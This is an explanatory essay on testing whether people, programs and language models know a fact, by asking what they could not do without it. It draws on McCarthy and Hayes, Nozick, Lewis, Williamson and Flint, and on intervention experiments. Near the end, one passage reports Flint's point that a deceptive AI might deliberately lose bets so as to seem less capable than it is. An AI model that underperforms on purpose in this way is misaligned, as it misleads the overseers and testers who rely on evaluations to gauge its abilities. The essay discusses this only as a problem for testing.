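# Testing whether an artificial system knows something by asking what it could not do without that knowledge

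## What the test asks

The counterfactual test for knowledge is a way to find out whether a person, an animal or a machine knows a fact. The tester picks something the subject can do and asks whether the subject could still do it without knowing the fact. If not, the subject's success is evidence that it knows the fact. Computer scientists were linking knowledge to ability in this way in the 1960s, and the same reasoning now applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

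Suppose a woman opens a safe with a five-digit combination on her first try. She does it again the next day, and again after the owner has changed the combination. Anyone watching will conclude that she knows the combination. There are 100,000 possible combinations, so someone guessing would almost certainly have failed. The change of combination matters too, because someone who guessed the first one correctly would then know it and could open the safe again without guessing.

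Safes gave trouble to McCarthy and Hayes, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper of 1969 that tried to write down, in formal logic, the facts a program would need in order to plan its actions. A safe with a key was easy: a person who stands at the safe and has a key that fits can open it. For a combination safe they could find nothing to put in the place of having the key. Anyone who dials the right number opens the safe, and it is unclear what "having" the number 34125 would even mean. What the person needs is to know that 34125 is the combination. So they introduced a term for a person's idea of the combination and wrote the knowledge as an equation:

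idea-of-combination(person, safe, situation) = combination(safe)

An instruction to dial a safe's combination may be useless to somebody who does not know it. But anybody who has an idea of what the combination is can follow an instruction to dial that, and the safe opens if the idea is correct. The computer scientist Munindar Singh recounts that Robert Moore later built a formal logic of knowledge on these ideas.

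### The argument and its terms

Let S be the subject, A the task, C the circumstances and p the fact. The test is then a short argument:

1. S can do A in circumstances C.
2. If S did not know p, S could not do A in C.
3. So S knows p.

The argument is valid. If S did not know p, then by the second premise S could not do A, which contradicts the first premise. Anyone who doubts the conclusion must therefore doubt one of the premises.

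The test depends heavily on C, because the woman at the safe might have a drill or a slip of paper with the number on it, and then her success would not show that she knew the number when she arrived. Similarly, in an example from McCarthy and Hayes, a person who does not know a friend's telephone number can look it up in the phone book and then dial it, gaining the missing knowledge while carrying out the plan. A language model with access to a search engine can also look up what it does not know. A tester who wants to find out what the model knew beforehand has to remove that access and say so in C.

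The second premise can be false even when C is strict. If the lock is so worn that it opens at any number, the woman's success is no evidence that she knows the combination, however often she repeats it.

The test concerns propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is the case, such as that Paris is in France. Know-how, such as knowing how to swim, seems to be different. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares standard philosophical definitions of knowledge with how language model researchers use the word, and finds inconsistencies and gaps in the researchers' usage. The distinction between know-how and propositional knowledge matters for the test because its first premise concerns an ability and its conclusion concerns a fact. A child riding a bicycle steers towards the side on which she is falling, but it does not follow that she knows that riders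 stay upright by doing this. She can ride without ever having had that thought, so the second premise is false for this fact.

Philosophers dispute how far knowing how to do something differs from knowing that something is true. On a view that goes back to Gilbert Ryle, a person knows how to do something only if they have the practical ability, so someone who has read every skiing manual may still not know how to ski. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, defends the opposing view that skilled action manifests knowledge of facts, so a surgeon who uses a scalpel skilfully is drawing on facts she has learned. If Stanley is right, every skill involves some factual knowledge, but the test concerns one named fact at a time, so someone who accepts his view still has to show that the skill being tested depends on knowing the particular fact p.

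The first premise is about what S *can* do, and one success does not establish that, because a capacity is something a system can do reliably across a stated range of circumstances. Someone who guesses on four-option multiple-choice questions has a one in four chance of answering one correctly, but only about a one in a million chance of answering ten in a row correctly.

The word "can" is also ambiguous when applied to programs, and McCarthy and Hayes listed several senses of it. In one sense, a program can achieve a goal if some subroutine would achieve it once loaded into memory and given control. In this sense a computer with a robot arm can open any combination safe, because a short routine exists to dial each combination, even if nobody knows which routine is the right one. In another sense, the information already in the program's memory implies that a certain subroutine will work,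 by a proof the program is able to check. In a third, the program's ordinary problem-solving procedure will find the subroutine whenever it takes on the goal. The test needs something like the third sense, because a program might hold all the information from which the combination follows but never work it out, and so fail to open the safe.

### What knowledge requires beyond a right answer

Most philosophers hold that knowledge requires truth. Nobody can know that Lyon is the capital of France, however sure they are, because it isn't. Most also hold that knowing something requires believing it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes a short argument from this second requirement to the conclusion that language models have beliefs. Many language models can say what the capital of France is, so people naturally take them to know it, and if they know it, they must believe it. The paper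 also gives a reason for caution. People learn about the world from dictionaries, but it is doubtful that a dictionary knows anything, so a correct sentence can inform its reader even if its source knows nothing.

True belief is not enough for knowledge, because a belief can be true by luck. For a long time the standard definition also required good reasons, making knowledge justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to this definition. In a similar case, a clerk finds a card marked "safe: 34125" in her manager's drawer. She has every reason to trust it, and 34125 is the combination of the safe in front of her. But the card belongs to an older safe, which the firm sold years ago and which happened to have the same combination. The clerk's belief is justified and true, but most philosophers would deny that she knows the combination, since her reasons have nothing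 to do with why she is right.

She still opens the safe as reliably as the manager does. McCarthy and Hayes's equation holds for both of them, and it would also hold for a person who had no reasons, only a correct hunch. The equation expresses having the right idea of the combination, which is less than knowledge as philosophers usually understand it but is enough to open the safe.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's characterisation of knowledge fits the test more closely. He says that to know something is to possess information and be able to use it to guide action. The dictionary contains the information that Paris is the capital of France but cannot use it to guide action. Likewise, the program's memory implies the combination, but the program never works it out and so cannot use it. On this view, being able to use information is part of knowing it, so a task in which the subject has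 to act on p is a natural place to look for knowledge of p.

Measuring knowledge by success alone would be a mistake. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, imagines somebody who grows up in a community that bans all technology, then enters the modern world and struggles to find food, housing and health care. A stranger teaches them to use a search engine. They clearly seem to have gained knowledge, and in most circumstances they now manage far better. But in a world where search engines give false answers, they would do worse than before the lesson. Whether the lesson improved their performance therefore depends on which circumstances one counts, which is one more reason to state C in advance. The example also shows that performance across all possible circumstances does not simply rise with what a person learns.

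### Applying the test to machines

You can usually find out whether a person knows something by asking them. If they sincerely say "I know the combination", that is some evidence that they do. The same words from a machine are much weaker evidence. A one-line program can print "I know that Paris is in France". A language model has learned from a vast amount of text in which people claim to know things, and it tends to produce such a claim where a person would probably have written one.

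*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues, more radically, that a model's words have no meaning at all, because meaning depends on intentions of a kind that models cannot plausibly have. If so, "I know that p" on a chatbot's screen is not even a claim. The paper grants that readers can still acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from such outputs, which would put the model in roughly the same position as the dictionary. This conclusion is contested, but we can discount a machine's reports about itself without accepting it, because a machine can so easily produce "I know that p" without knowing that p.

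Another way to avoid the test would be to look inside the machine. McCarthy and Hayes had reason to be hopeful about this. The program they had in mind would store its beliefs about the world as sentences in a logical language, and they pointed out that a program can have far more powerful introspection than a person, since its makers can let it inspect all of its own memory. One could find out whether such a program had the information that Paris is in France by searching for that sentence.

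Language models do not store a list of sentences stating what they know. They are connectionist systems, networks of simple units joined by numerical connections. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) takes it as established that such systems have no explicit knowledge, but argues that they can have tacit knowledge, carried by internal states that nobody wrote out as sentences. Researchers have to discover those states by experiment, which requires some idea of which behaviour the states are supposed to explain.

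Behaviour can mislead as well. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, whose programmers had worked out in advance a good reply to any question a judge might ask. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) brings up this example because of a similar worry that some answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, might be exact or approximate copies of passages in its training text. A system that can repeat a sentence about Paris may be unable to do anything else with it. A tester who keeps the second premise in mind will therefore look for tasks in which copying doesn't help.

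### How a language model works

A language model is a function that takes in text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The function contains a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In training, a computer runs the model on passages from an enormous collection of text, compares its predictions with the words that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those words more probable. After many such steps, the developers stop and keep the weights. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) points out that, strictly speaking, the model consists only of these trained weights and the layout of the network. To use the model, someone supplies a prompt, which is the text to be continued. The network turns the prompt into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of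 which uses its weights to compute new numbers, called activations, from the previous ones. The activations change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training. The last layer produces the probabilities, and the software picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers of chatbots usually train the model further, on examples of good answers and on human ratings, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it with more questions.

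*Talking About Large Language Models* draws the sceptical conclusion from this picture that the bare model does not "really" know anything, because all it does, at bottom, is predict sequences of words. Budding takes the more favourable view that a system trained only to predict the next word might still acquire semantic rules, since such rules could help it predict. A description of the training does not settle which view is right. After "The capital of France is", the likeliest next word is "Paris". A model could produce that word because it has the information and can use it in many other ways, or only because this string of words was so common in its training text. The sceptic has to maintain that familiarity with word sequences would be enough for harder tasks too, and the second premise is about whether it would be.

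In the safe example, the second premise is easy to justify because the lock opens to only one number in 100,000 and C excludes the drill and the slip of paper. Anyone can check this by examining the lock before the woman touches the dial. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a language model might get an answer right. The model might have the fact in its weights, get it from the prompt, or rely on a pattern in how people word such questions. A tester can establish the first premise by varying the task and running it enough times, but it is unclear what could justify the second.

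## The conditional in the test, and how it can mislead

The second premise of the test, that S could not do A without knowing p, is a counterfactual conditional, meaning a statement about what would be true if things were different. What actually happened does not settle whether such a statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) contrasts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", which is true because somebody killed Kennedy, with "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", which is false if Oswald acted alone. So a tester can have a complete record of what a machine has done and still not know what it would have done if it had not known p.

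### When a counterfactual is true

The account most popular among philosophers comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. They rank possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been, by how closely they resemble the actual world. "If X were so, Y would be so" is true when Y holds in all of the closest worlds in which X holds. Lewis did not assume that there is always a closest world, so his exact condition is that either X holds in no possible world, or some world with both X and Y is closer to ours than any world with X but without Y.

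Suppose I have a dry match that I never strike. If I had struck it, it would have lit, because the closest worlds in which I strike it have oxygen in the room. If I had struck it in a room without oxygen, it would not have lit. Adding a condition can turn a true counterfactual into a false one, so the circumstances C have to be the same in both premises of the test.

We can easily count the wrong resemblances when judging how close a world is to ours. The philosopher Kit Fine imagined that President Nixon had a button that would start a nuclear war. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a war. But a world in which he presses it and a wire happens to fail looks far more like ours than a world with a nuclear war does. Lewis replied by ranking what makes a world close. Avoiding large breaches of the laws of nature matters most, then keeping as much of history as possible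 exactly as it was, and then avoiding small breaches. Rough likeness counts for little or nothing. The failing wire is an extra small breach that does not restore an exact match, so it makes that world more distant.

The ranking has known counterexamples, but it is a sensible guide for testing machines. If a language model knows that Paris is the capital of France, the relevant world without this knowledge matches ours until shortly before the test, when the model loses this one piece of information. A world in which France chose another capital, or in which the developers used different training text, departs from ours much earlier.

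The safe example does not strictly fit the account, because someone who does not know the combination might guess it, so it is not quite true that she *would* fail on her first try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general argument of this kind by Alan Hájek, who holds that most ordinary counterfactuals are false because almost anything has a tiny physical chance of happening. A tester can avoid the dispute by saying instead that if she did not know the combination, she would have a one in 100,000 chance of opening the safe. Her success then makes it probable, though not certain, that she knows it. If the tester initially thought there was a 1 per cent chance that she knew it, and if knowing it guarantees success, one success raises that to about 99.9 per cent.

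### Why the argument is valid and can still be circular

The test's inference is valid on the Stalnaker-Lewis account. If S in fact lacked the knowledge, the actual world would be among the closest worlds in which S lacks it, because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. The conditional would then imply that S cannot do A in the actual world, which contradicts the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* calls this assumption about closeness "weak centering" and notes that most theorists accept the rule of inference that depends on it, at least for simple conditionals.

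The rule is less secure when the second half of the conditional contains another "if". "S could not do A" may contain a hidden one, because on one old analysis "S can do A" means that if S tried to do A, S would succeed. The tester can remove the hidden "if" by running the trials and then using the conditional "If S had not known p, S would have failed most of these trials."

Counterfactuals also differ from ordinary logical implications in that "if A, then B" does not guarantee "if not B, then not A". In Lewis's example, Olga went to a party and Boris stayed away to avoid her, although she was eager to see him. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. It does not follow that if Olga had not gone, Boris would not have gone, since he would gladly have gone without her.

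To support the second premise, the tester therefore needs to know what happens to the ability when the knowledge is missing. Finding that the two always occur together is not enough. Suppose a program learned from a manual how to convert temperatures, and the same page mentions that Anders Celsius was Swedish. It may be true that if the program could convert temperatures, it would know that Celsius was Swedish. But if it didn't know this, it could still convert temperatures, because the formula doesn't use that fact.

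A more basic difficulty arises when the tester is already sure that S can do A. If S does not know p, then S can do A without knowing p, and the conditional is false. The tester therefore cannot reasonably be more confident of the conditional than of the conclusion that S knows p. For example, someone who gives a chatbot a 60 per cent chance of knowing p can give the conditional at most a 60 per cent chance of being true.

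This is harmless if the conditional has independent support. In the case of the safe, examining the lock raises confidence in both the conditional and the conclusion. But people often believe the conditional only because success at the task seems to them to require knowledge. The argument "It answered correctly, and it couldn't have done that without knowing" then only restates the claim that it knew.

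### Changing the fact and changing the knower

One can look for independent support by varying either the fact or the subject's knowledge of it and seeing whether performance changes. The choice between them matters a great deal.

The best-known theory of knowledge that varies the fact is that of the philosopher Robert Nozick. According to Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, S knows that p when four conditions hold:

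1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were false, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

Philosophers call condition 3 sensitivity and condition 4 adherence. The clerk who found the combination on a card that belonged to an older safe fails sensitivity. If 34125 were not the combination of the safe in front of her, the card would still be in the drawer and she would still believe 34125 was the combination, so she does not know it.

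Nozick includes condition 4, which looks redundant because p is true and S believes it, to rule out a certain kind of case. In his example, a man floats in a tank whose operators stimulate his brain to give him whatever beliefs they like. Today they make him believe that he is in a tank. He meets condition 3, because he wouldn't believe this if he weren't in the tank. But he fails condition 4, because the operators could easily have given him some other belief while he floated there.

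On this theory, what someone knows can depend on things they never come across. A man who sees a real barn from the road knows that it is a barn if he is in ordinary countryside, but not if he is in a district full of papier-mâché imitations, because he might well have seen an imitation and believed the same thing. Two machines with identical insides could differ in the same way, so examining a machine's insides would not always be enough to show that it knows something.

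Flint proposes testing for knowledge by changing the world at the last moment. In Flint's example, a computer drives a go-kart towards a right turn, using a camera to estimate the turn's shape and plan its steering. If everything were frozen as the kart entered the turn and a left turn were put there instead, the kart would steer badly, because it would already be partly committed to going right. It would have done better if it had approached a left turn in the usual way, and Flint takes this difference as a sign that the kart had accumulated knowledge of the turn.

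A cruder go-kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, then corrects its course and carries on. Swapping the turn doesn't affect how well it drives. Nor does it affect a kart that drives the same way but records all its sensor readings on a hard drive. That kart contains more information about the course than the one that plans, but it doesn't use the information to drive. For a general test, Flint suggests moving an agent without warning into many environments similar to its own and comparing its performance in each with how it would have performed had it been there from the start. The more systematic the loss in performance, the more the agent had learned about its original environment.

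Nozick's sensitivity condition requires a belief to change along with the fact, whereas Flint's test detects knowledge by its failure to change when the fact does. A language model can satisfy both. If France had moved its capital to Lyon in 1950, the training text would have named Lyon as the capital, and the model would probably answer "Lyon". But if the capital moved this morning, the model would still answer "Paris".

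Neither result shows that a task *needs* the knowledge. After the swap, the go-kart that plans is wrong about the turn, and a wrong belief can hurt performance more than having no belief. Flint also describes a computer that must locate a satellite before making its only transmission. Before it has any data, it has a fairly good chance of finding the satellite wherever it is. Once it has settled on a position, it will do badly if the satellite is somewhere else. A tester who looked only at the bad result would underestimate how well the computer could do with no information.

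The second premise is about lacking knowledge, so the natural way to examine it is to keep p true and suppose that S loses its knowledge of p. John Wentworth illustrates this loss in a comment on Flint's essay. A medieval smith can treat two kinds of iron differently only if he can tell them apart. Losing information is thus like acquiring a constraint on what one can do.

Varying the knower is the only usable option for necessary truths, such as those of arithmetic. The product of 17 and 23 is 391 and could not have been anything else. On the standard account, any claim about what would happen if it were something else is true, because there is no possible world to supply a counterexample. Everybody who believes that 17 × 23 is 391 therefore meets the sensitivity condition, even somebody who guessed. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* surveys the puzzle that such conditionals pose for standard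 theories. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* presents a later theory in Nozick's tradition that aims to cover necessary truths, and it credits Nozick's analysis with the same aim. But even if one of these theories is right, no tester can put a calculator in an environment where 17 × 23 is 392. A calculator that does not know the product is possible, and a tester can try to make one.

### Removing knowledge by intervention

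A tester who removes p has to decide what else to leave in place. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a version of this problem in 1947. If I had struck the match, the oxygen would still have been there, but the match would not have stayed unlit. Goodman thought we should keep the facts compatible with striking the match, but he could explain the right kind of compatibility only with more counterfactuals. Similarly, to decide whether a model could still name the river that runs through the French capital if it did not know that Paris is the capital of France, the tester would first have to answer another counterfactual question, about what else the model would still know.

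An approach associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward makes counterfactuals easier to evaluate. It represents a system as a set of variables, with equations for how some of them depend on others. To find out what would happen if a variable had a different value, one makes an intervention, which means cutting the variable off from its usual causes and setting it to the new value while leaving the rest of the system as it was. One then uses the remaining equations to work out the effects. The counterfactual is true if the result it describes follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers still disagree about whether the equations themselves can be understood without counterfactuals. A tester with access to a machine can at least make the change and observe what happens.

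Here is an example with invented numbers. A delivery company's program stores facts about a town's roads, each as a separate entry. One of these facts, p, is that Mill Bridge is closed on Sundays. The tester gives the program 200 Sunday deliveries for which the shortest route crosses the bridge, and counts a success whenever the program plans a route that a truck can drive. The program succeeds on 190 deliveries before the tester deletes the entry for p. Afterward it succeeds on 30, because roadworks elsewhere happen to send those trucks another way.

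The fall from 190 to 30 might have nothing to do with the bridge. If deleting any entry scrambled the program's index, the program could no longer look up streets and would fail at almost everything. So the tester restores p and does a control removal, which deletes an equal amount of unrelated information. Without the entry for a tunnel that shuts at night, the program succeeds on 186 deliveries. Removing an entry in general causes about 4 more failures, and removing p causes 160. This is good evidence that the program would mostly fail without p.

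An unrelated control does not detect every kind of damage. Suppose the deletion also removed the fact that Mill Bridge crosses the river. The program might then fail because its map is missing the crossing, and deleting a fact about a tunnel across town would not reveal this. A better control would be another fact from the same record, such as the bridge's weight limit. The tester should also repeat the comparison with several controls and check that weekday deliveries still go as well as before.

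Removing one fact is harder when a machine does not store its facts separately. A tester can delete the product of 17 and 23 from a lookup table and leave all the others intact. A program that uses long multiplication has no such entry to delete, and a change that stops it from computing 391 would probably spoil many other products too. The tester may then have shown only that the task depends on being able to multiply.

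### Backups

Suppose the delivery program also has a log of failed deliveries. If it finds no opening times for a bridge, a second routine searches the log, notices that trucks have turned back from Mill Bridge every Sunday, and plans a route that avoids it. This is a backup: a second internal route to the same performance, which takes over when the first is removed. The invented results now look like this:

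| Deliveries planned successfully, out of 200 | Nothing removed | Bridge entry removed | Tunnel entry removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program without a backup | 190 | 30 | 186 |
| Program with a backup | 190 | 184 | 186 |

The program with the backup makes 6 fewer deliveries when p is removed, a drop hardly larger than the control's. A tester who knew nothing about the log would conclude that the program had not relied on any knowledge about the bridge. This would be a false negative, because the program knew that the bridge shuts on Sundays and used this fact on every run until the tester deleted it.

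One explanation is that the tester never made the "if" part of the conditional true. The program can still work out from the log that the bridge shuts on Sundays, so it arguably still knows p. The tester can fix this by also removing the relevant part of the log, and enlarging the control removal to match. If the program then succeeded on 28 deliveries, but on 181 after the enlarged control removal, the tester would have found the dependence that the backup had hidden.

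Some backup methods don't require p. For example, the program might have a rule that sends trucks along whatever route a human driver took last. If the tester deleted the entry and the log, the program would no longer know that the bridge shuts on Sundays, but it could still do the task by following the rule. The second premise would then be false, even though the program knew p and normally used it. The tester can exclude the rule from C and ask what the program could do when it has to plan its own routes.

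Philosophers of causation met the same problem earlier. Nozick observes that a fact can cause a belief even if a backup cause would have produced the belief without it. The causal claim is then true even though the counterfactual is false. Maudlin (2004) likewise denies that an effect must depend counterfactually on its cause. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, imagines a fragile glass that, if struck, would immediately lose the property that makes it fragile and gain a different one that also makes it fragile. The glass would break, but not because of the property that makes it fragile while it sits on the shelf.

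A backup can also lie outside the system. Lewis's example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to annoy because he has a very big brother. Lewis denies that being dangerous to annoy is a disposition of Willie's, because the danger comes from something in his brother. A program that can ask a search engine about the bridge is like Willie, but the tester can cut the connection. Internal backups are harder to exclude, because removing one does not rule out another, and researchers have measured this kind of self-repair in neural networks. A clear fall in performance, with a good control, is therefore better evidence that p mattered than the absence of a fall is evidence that p did not matter.

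### When the test changes what it measures

Removing p can also change the capacity in a way unrelated to lacking p. Suppose the delivery program has a safety check that stops it from planning any route near a bridge whose entry is blank. Deleting p then reduces its score to zero, even though it might have completed some of these deliveries without p if the check were absent. The tunnel control would not reveal the problem unless the program had the same check for tunnels.

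Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy, a term due to Robert Shope. It arises because making the "if" part of a conditional true can change what the conditional is supposed to measure. For example, an ideally rational version of me would believe that she is ideally rational, but it doesn't follow that I should believe I am.

Conditional theories of free will face the same difficulty. Zvolenszky, in *Conditionals, Dispositions, and Free Will*, discusses Ferenc Huoranszki's theory, on which someone was free to do a thing they did not do if they would have done it had they chosen to, *provided* that their ability to do it had not changed. The tester can add a similar clause and ask what the program would do without p if its other means of planning routes still worked as before. In practice, this might mean running the program many times, filling the blank entry with opening times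 picked at random from other bridges so that the safety check is not triggered. Listing the bridge as always open in every run would also avoid the check, but this false entry would mislead the program, as the wrong estimate misleads the satellite tracker.

The first premise can also be false, because a system may know p and still fail the task. A poison is disposed to kill, but it doesn't kill if the victim takes the antidote. *Teleological Dispositions* uses this example and traces the term "mask", for such an obstacle, to the philosopher Mark Johnston. Similarly, a chatbot might be able to complete a telephone number while a filter blocks every number from reaching the screen. To a tester who sees only the screen, the chatbot will seem to lack both the capacity and the knowledge.

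The obvious repair is to remove the mask, or at least to include its absence in C. Lewis does roughly this for poisons, saying they are disposed to kill if somebody takes them *without the antidote*. Schlosser argues in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that Lewis's own theory does not solve the problem of masks, but a modified version can.

Lewis meant his theory for a different problem, which he credits to the philosopher C. B. Martin. Some dispositions, which Lewis calls finkish, disappear when tested. For example, a sorcerer protects a fragile glass by standing ready to cast a spell that would make it unbreakable the moment anything struck it. The glass is exactly like other fragile glasses from the same production line, so it is fragile, but it wouldn't break if struck. A more realistic case is a live wire with a circuit breaker that cuts the current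 before it can electrocute the person who touches the wire.

A computer that erases its stored passwords when someone connects a diagnostic cable behaves in the same way. It can log in to its accounts until a tester connects the cable to check. A test can also supply the knowledge it is meant to detect. A program asked "Did you know that Mill Bridge shuts on Sundays?" can learn of the closure from the question and may then plan its routes perfectly. Its success shows that it knows about the closure now, but not that it knew before the question.

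Lewis suggests finding the property that underlies the disposition and asking what would happen if the thing kept that property for long enough to respond. The sorcerer's glass counts as fragile because it would break if it kept its present structure when struck. He warns against holding everything about the glass fixed, because a glass that could not bend or vibrate would not break either. Similarly, someone testing a language model should keep its weights as they were before the test but let its activations change, because the model could not compute an answer if they were fixed. *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (Gebharter, 2021) uses networks of causally connected variables to analyze both masks and finks, which brings these repairs close to the interventions described above.

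A machine might also hide its abilities deliberately. Betting often reveals what someone believes, but in the comments on his essay *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) points out that a deceptive AI might accept losing bets to seem less intelligent than it is. Its failures would then be weak evidence of what it knows. He would therefore like to examine its internals directly, though he accepts that this may be impossible.

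### Knowledge that nobody uses

Flint gives a counterexample to his own test. A ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. Nothing the crew did depended on the map, so moving the ship to a different coast at the last moment would not have changed the crew's performance. Yet anyone on board would have seen knowledge of the coast accumulating. Similarly, Flint says he would want to know if his robot vacuum cleaner were building a model of human psychology, even if it never acted on the model.

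The counterfactual test works better here because it is about what S *can* do. The tester can invent a task where the map would help, such as steering into a harbour at night, and ask how well the crew would do with and without the map. The storm that sinks the ship makes a successful voyage a remote possibility, but Lewis's account allows conditionals about remote possibilities. For the vacuum cleaner, the tester could connect the unused model to the task of predicting what people will do, then compare the vacuum cleaner's performance with and without the model.

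If the tester may add whatever the system needs to use its information, this repair also lets the go-kart that only records data pass the test. With an added program that turns its sensor readings into a plan of the course, it will take the turns well. Flint is interested in information that is ready for use in action. He would be less worried by a vacuum cleaner that had only recorded videos of people, even if someone could use them to construct a model of human psychology. The tester therefore has to state in C how much help the system may have, and any help that turns raw data into p should count as part of a different system.

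## Whether any capacity requires knowledge and not just true belief

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates compares a guide who knows the road to Larissa with one who has never travelled it but has a correct opinion about which way it runs. He says the second will guide people just as well as the first, as long as his opinion stays correct, and concludes that true opinion is as good a guide to action as knowledge.

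This is a problem for the counterfactual test, which infers knowledge from a capacity. If a true belief would give the subject the same capacity, we cannot tell from success at the task whether the subject has knowledge or only a true belief. The clerk who found the right combination on a card meant for a different safe can open the safe, but like the second guide, she has only a true belief.

Removing the information doesn't test whether a task requires knowledge or just true belief. Suppose a tester made the manager forget the combination. He would then fail to open the safe, which seems to support the conditional "if he did not know the combination, he could not open the safe." But the clerk would also fail if she forgot it, and for her the conditional is false, since she can open the safe now without knowing the combination. The experiment shows only that each of them needs to have the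 right number in mind. To show that someone needs to *know* it, the tester would have to remove the knowledge, leave the true belief in place, and find a task that the person then fails.

A few philosophers, including Crispin Sartwell, have argued that knowledge is simply true belief. On that view, the clerk knows the combination, and there is no further capacity to look for. Most philosophers disagree, and they need to explain what a person who knows can do that the clerk cannot.

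### Holding on to a belief

Socrates answers that true opinions are like the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless someone tied them down. An opinion becomes knowledge when its owner works out why it is true, and after that it stays put. On this view the second guide is as good as the first for now but is more likely to lose his way later, perhaps because a stranger tells him he is on the wrong road.

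Timothy Williamson gives a modern version in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). A burglar spends all night searching a house for a diamond, although he is more likely to be caught the longer he stays. A good explanation is that he knew there was a diamond in the house. A true belief that there was one is a worse explanation, because it might have rested only on someone telling him, wrongly, that the diamond was under the bed. He would then have looked there, found nothing and gone home, even though the diamond was in a drawer.

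The capacity in this example is persistence, meaning that the burglar can go on using a truth after discoveries that seem to count against it. But knowledge only makes persistence more likely. Suppose 90 out of 100 burglars who know there is a diamond would still be searching at dawn, as would 40 out of 100 who merely have a true belief that there is one. If a burglar was equally likely to be of either kind when he broke in, finding him still searching at dawn raises the probability that he knew to about 69 per cent. This is much weaker evidence of knowledge than opening a combination lock is of having the right number.

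A stubborn true belief would provide this capacity just as well. A burglar who is convinced by a dream that the house contains a diamond, and who never changes his mind, will search until dawn just as a burglar who knows it is there would. Williamson's claim is about people who respond sensibly to evidence, and they can lose knowledge too. If a sensible burglar who knows the diamond is there finds a forged receipt for its sale last week, he will stop believing it is there, and so will no longer know it.

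The tester can catch the dreamer by sending him into a house without a diamond and showing him good evidence that there isn't one, because he will keep searching anyway. A more demanding capacity would therefore be to keep a belief when the evidence against it is weak and give it up when the evidence is strong. But someone whose belief is true only by luck can do this too. Suppose a burglar has heard five separate lies, each putting the diamond in a different room, and the house happens to contain one that none of the liars knew about. When he doesn't find it in one room, he reasonably tries the next. He responds to evidence as well as anyone and is still searching at dawn, but he does not know that there is a diamond in the house.

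Persistence is even less informative in a machine that stores facts in a file, because any entry stays there until something deletes it. If a typist had correctly guessed that Mill Bridge is closed on Sundays, the delivery program would keep that entry as long as any other. A language model's answers can change during a conversation, because everything the user types becomes part of the prompt. So a tester could check whether the model still answers "Paris" when a user insists, without giving a reason, that the capital of France is Lyon, and whether it changes its answer when the prompt contains a credible report that the government has moved. A model that does both is using its information more as a knower would, though it could still have acquired that information by luck.

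### Acting on the fact itself

The philosopher John Hyman distinguishes knowledge from true belief by the reasons a person can have. On his theory, which Campbell sets out and builds on in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, S knows that p if and only if the fact that p can be S's reason for doing, believing, wanting or doubting something. In Campbell's example, somebody who knows that the pangolin is endangered can give money to a wildlife charity for that reason, or doubt for the same reason that she will ever see one in the wild. The list of verbs is open-ended, so knowledge on this theory is a very general capacity, and someone who loses it can no longer be guided by the fact.

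Hyman supports the theory with a Gettier case from Jonathan Dancy. Henry turns on his television on the day of the Wimbledon final, sees McEnroe beat Connors, and concludes that McEnroe is this year's champion. But the cameras have failed, and he is watching a recording of last year's final while McEnroe beats Connors again on the court. Henry's belief is true and justified, but he doesn't know that McEnroe is the champion. Hyman adds that Henry's brother stood to win £100 if McEnroe won, so Henry infers that his brother has won the money.

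Henry drew this inference because he *believed* that McEnroe is this year's champion. It seems wrong to say that he drew it because McEnroe is the champion. Henry would probably agree if he found out about the recording. He could say "I thought my brother had won because I thought McEnroe was the champion", but he could not comfortably leave out the second "I thought". Similarly, the clerk dials 34125 because she believes it is the combination, whereas the manager dials it because it is the combination.

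If Hyman is right, the capacity to act for the reason that something is so requires knowledge and not just true belief, but it is of little use to a tester. Henry and a spectator at the court both conclude that Henry's brother has won £100, and both might telephone to congratulate him. A tester cannot tell from what they do whether they are acting on the fact or only on a belief about it. To find out, the tester has to learn where each belief came from, which is already enough to judge whether Henry knows. The conditional "without knowing that McEnroe won, Henry could not act for the reason that McEnroe won" follows directly from Hyman's theory, so it gives no independent support to a claim about Henry.

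The theory is also disputed. Hughes (2014), in *Is knowledge the ability to φ for the reason that p?*, argues that a person can act for the reason that p without knowing that p. Henry's case leaves this open because today's match had no influence on what he saw. Hughes uses Gettier cases in which the fact that p is a cause of the belief that p. Campbell groups Hughes's objection with others that rely on "fake barn" cases, which are troublesome for Hyman. Suppose Nozick's driver, who sees a real barn among papier-mâché imitations, pulls over to shelter in it when it starts to rain. The barn caused his belief in the ordinary way, through his eyes, and it seems natural to say that he stopped because there was a barn there. But many philosophers, including Nozick, hold that he did not know there was a barn there.

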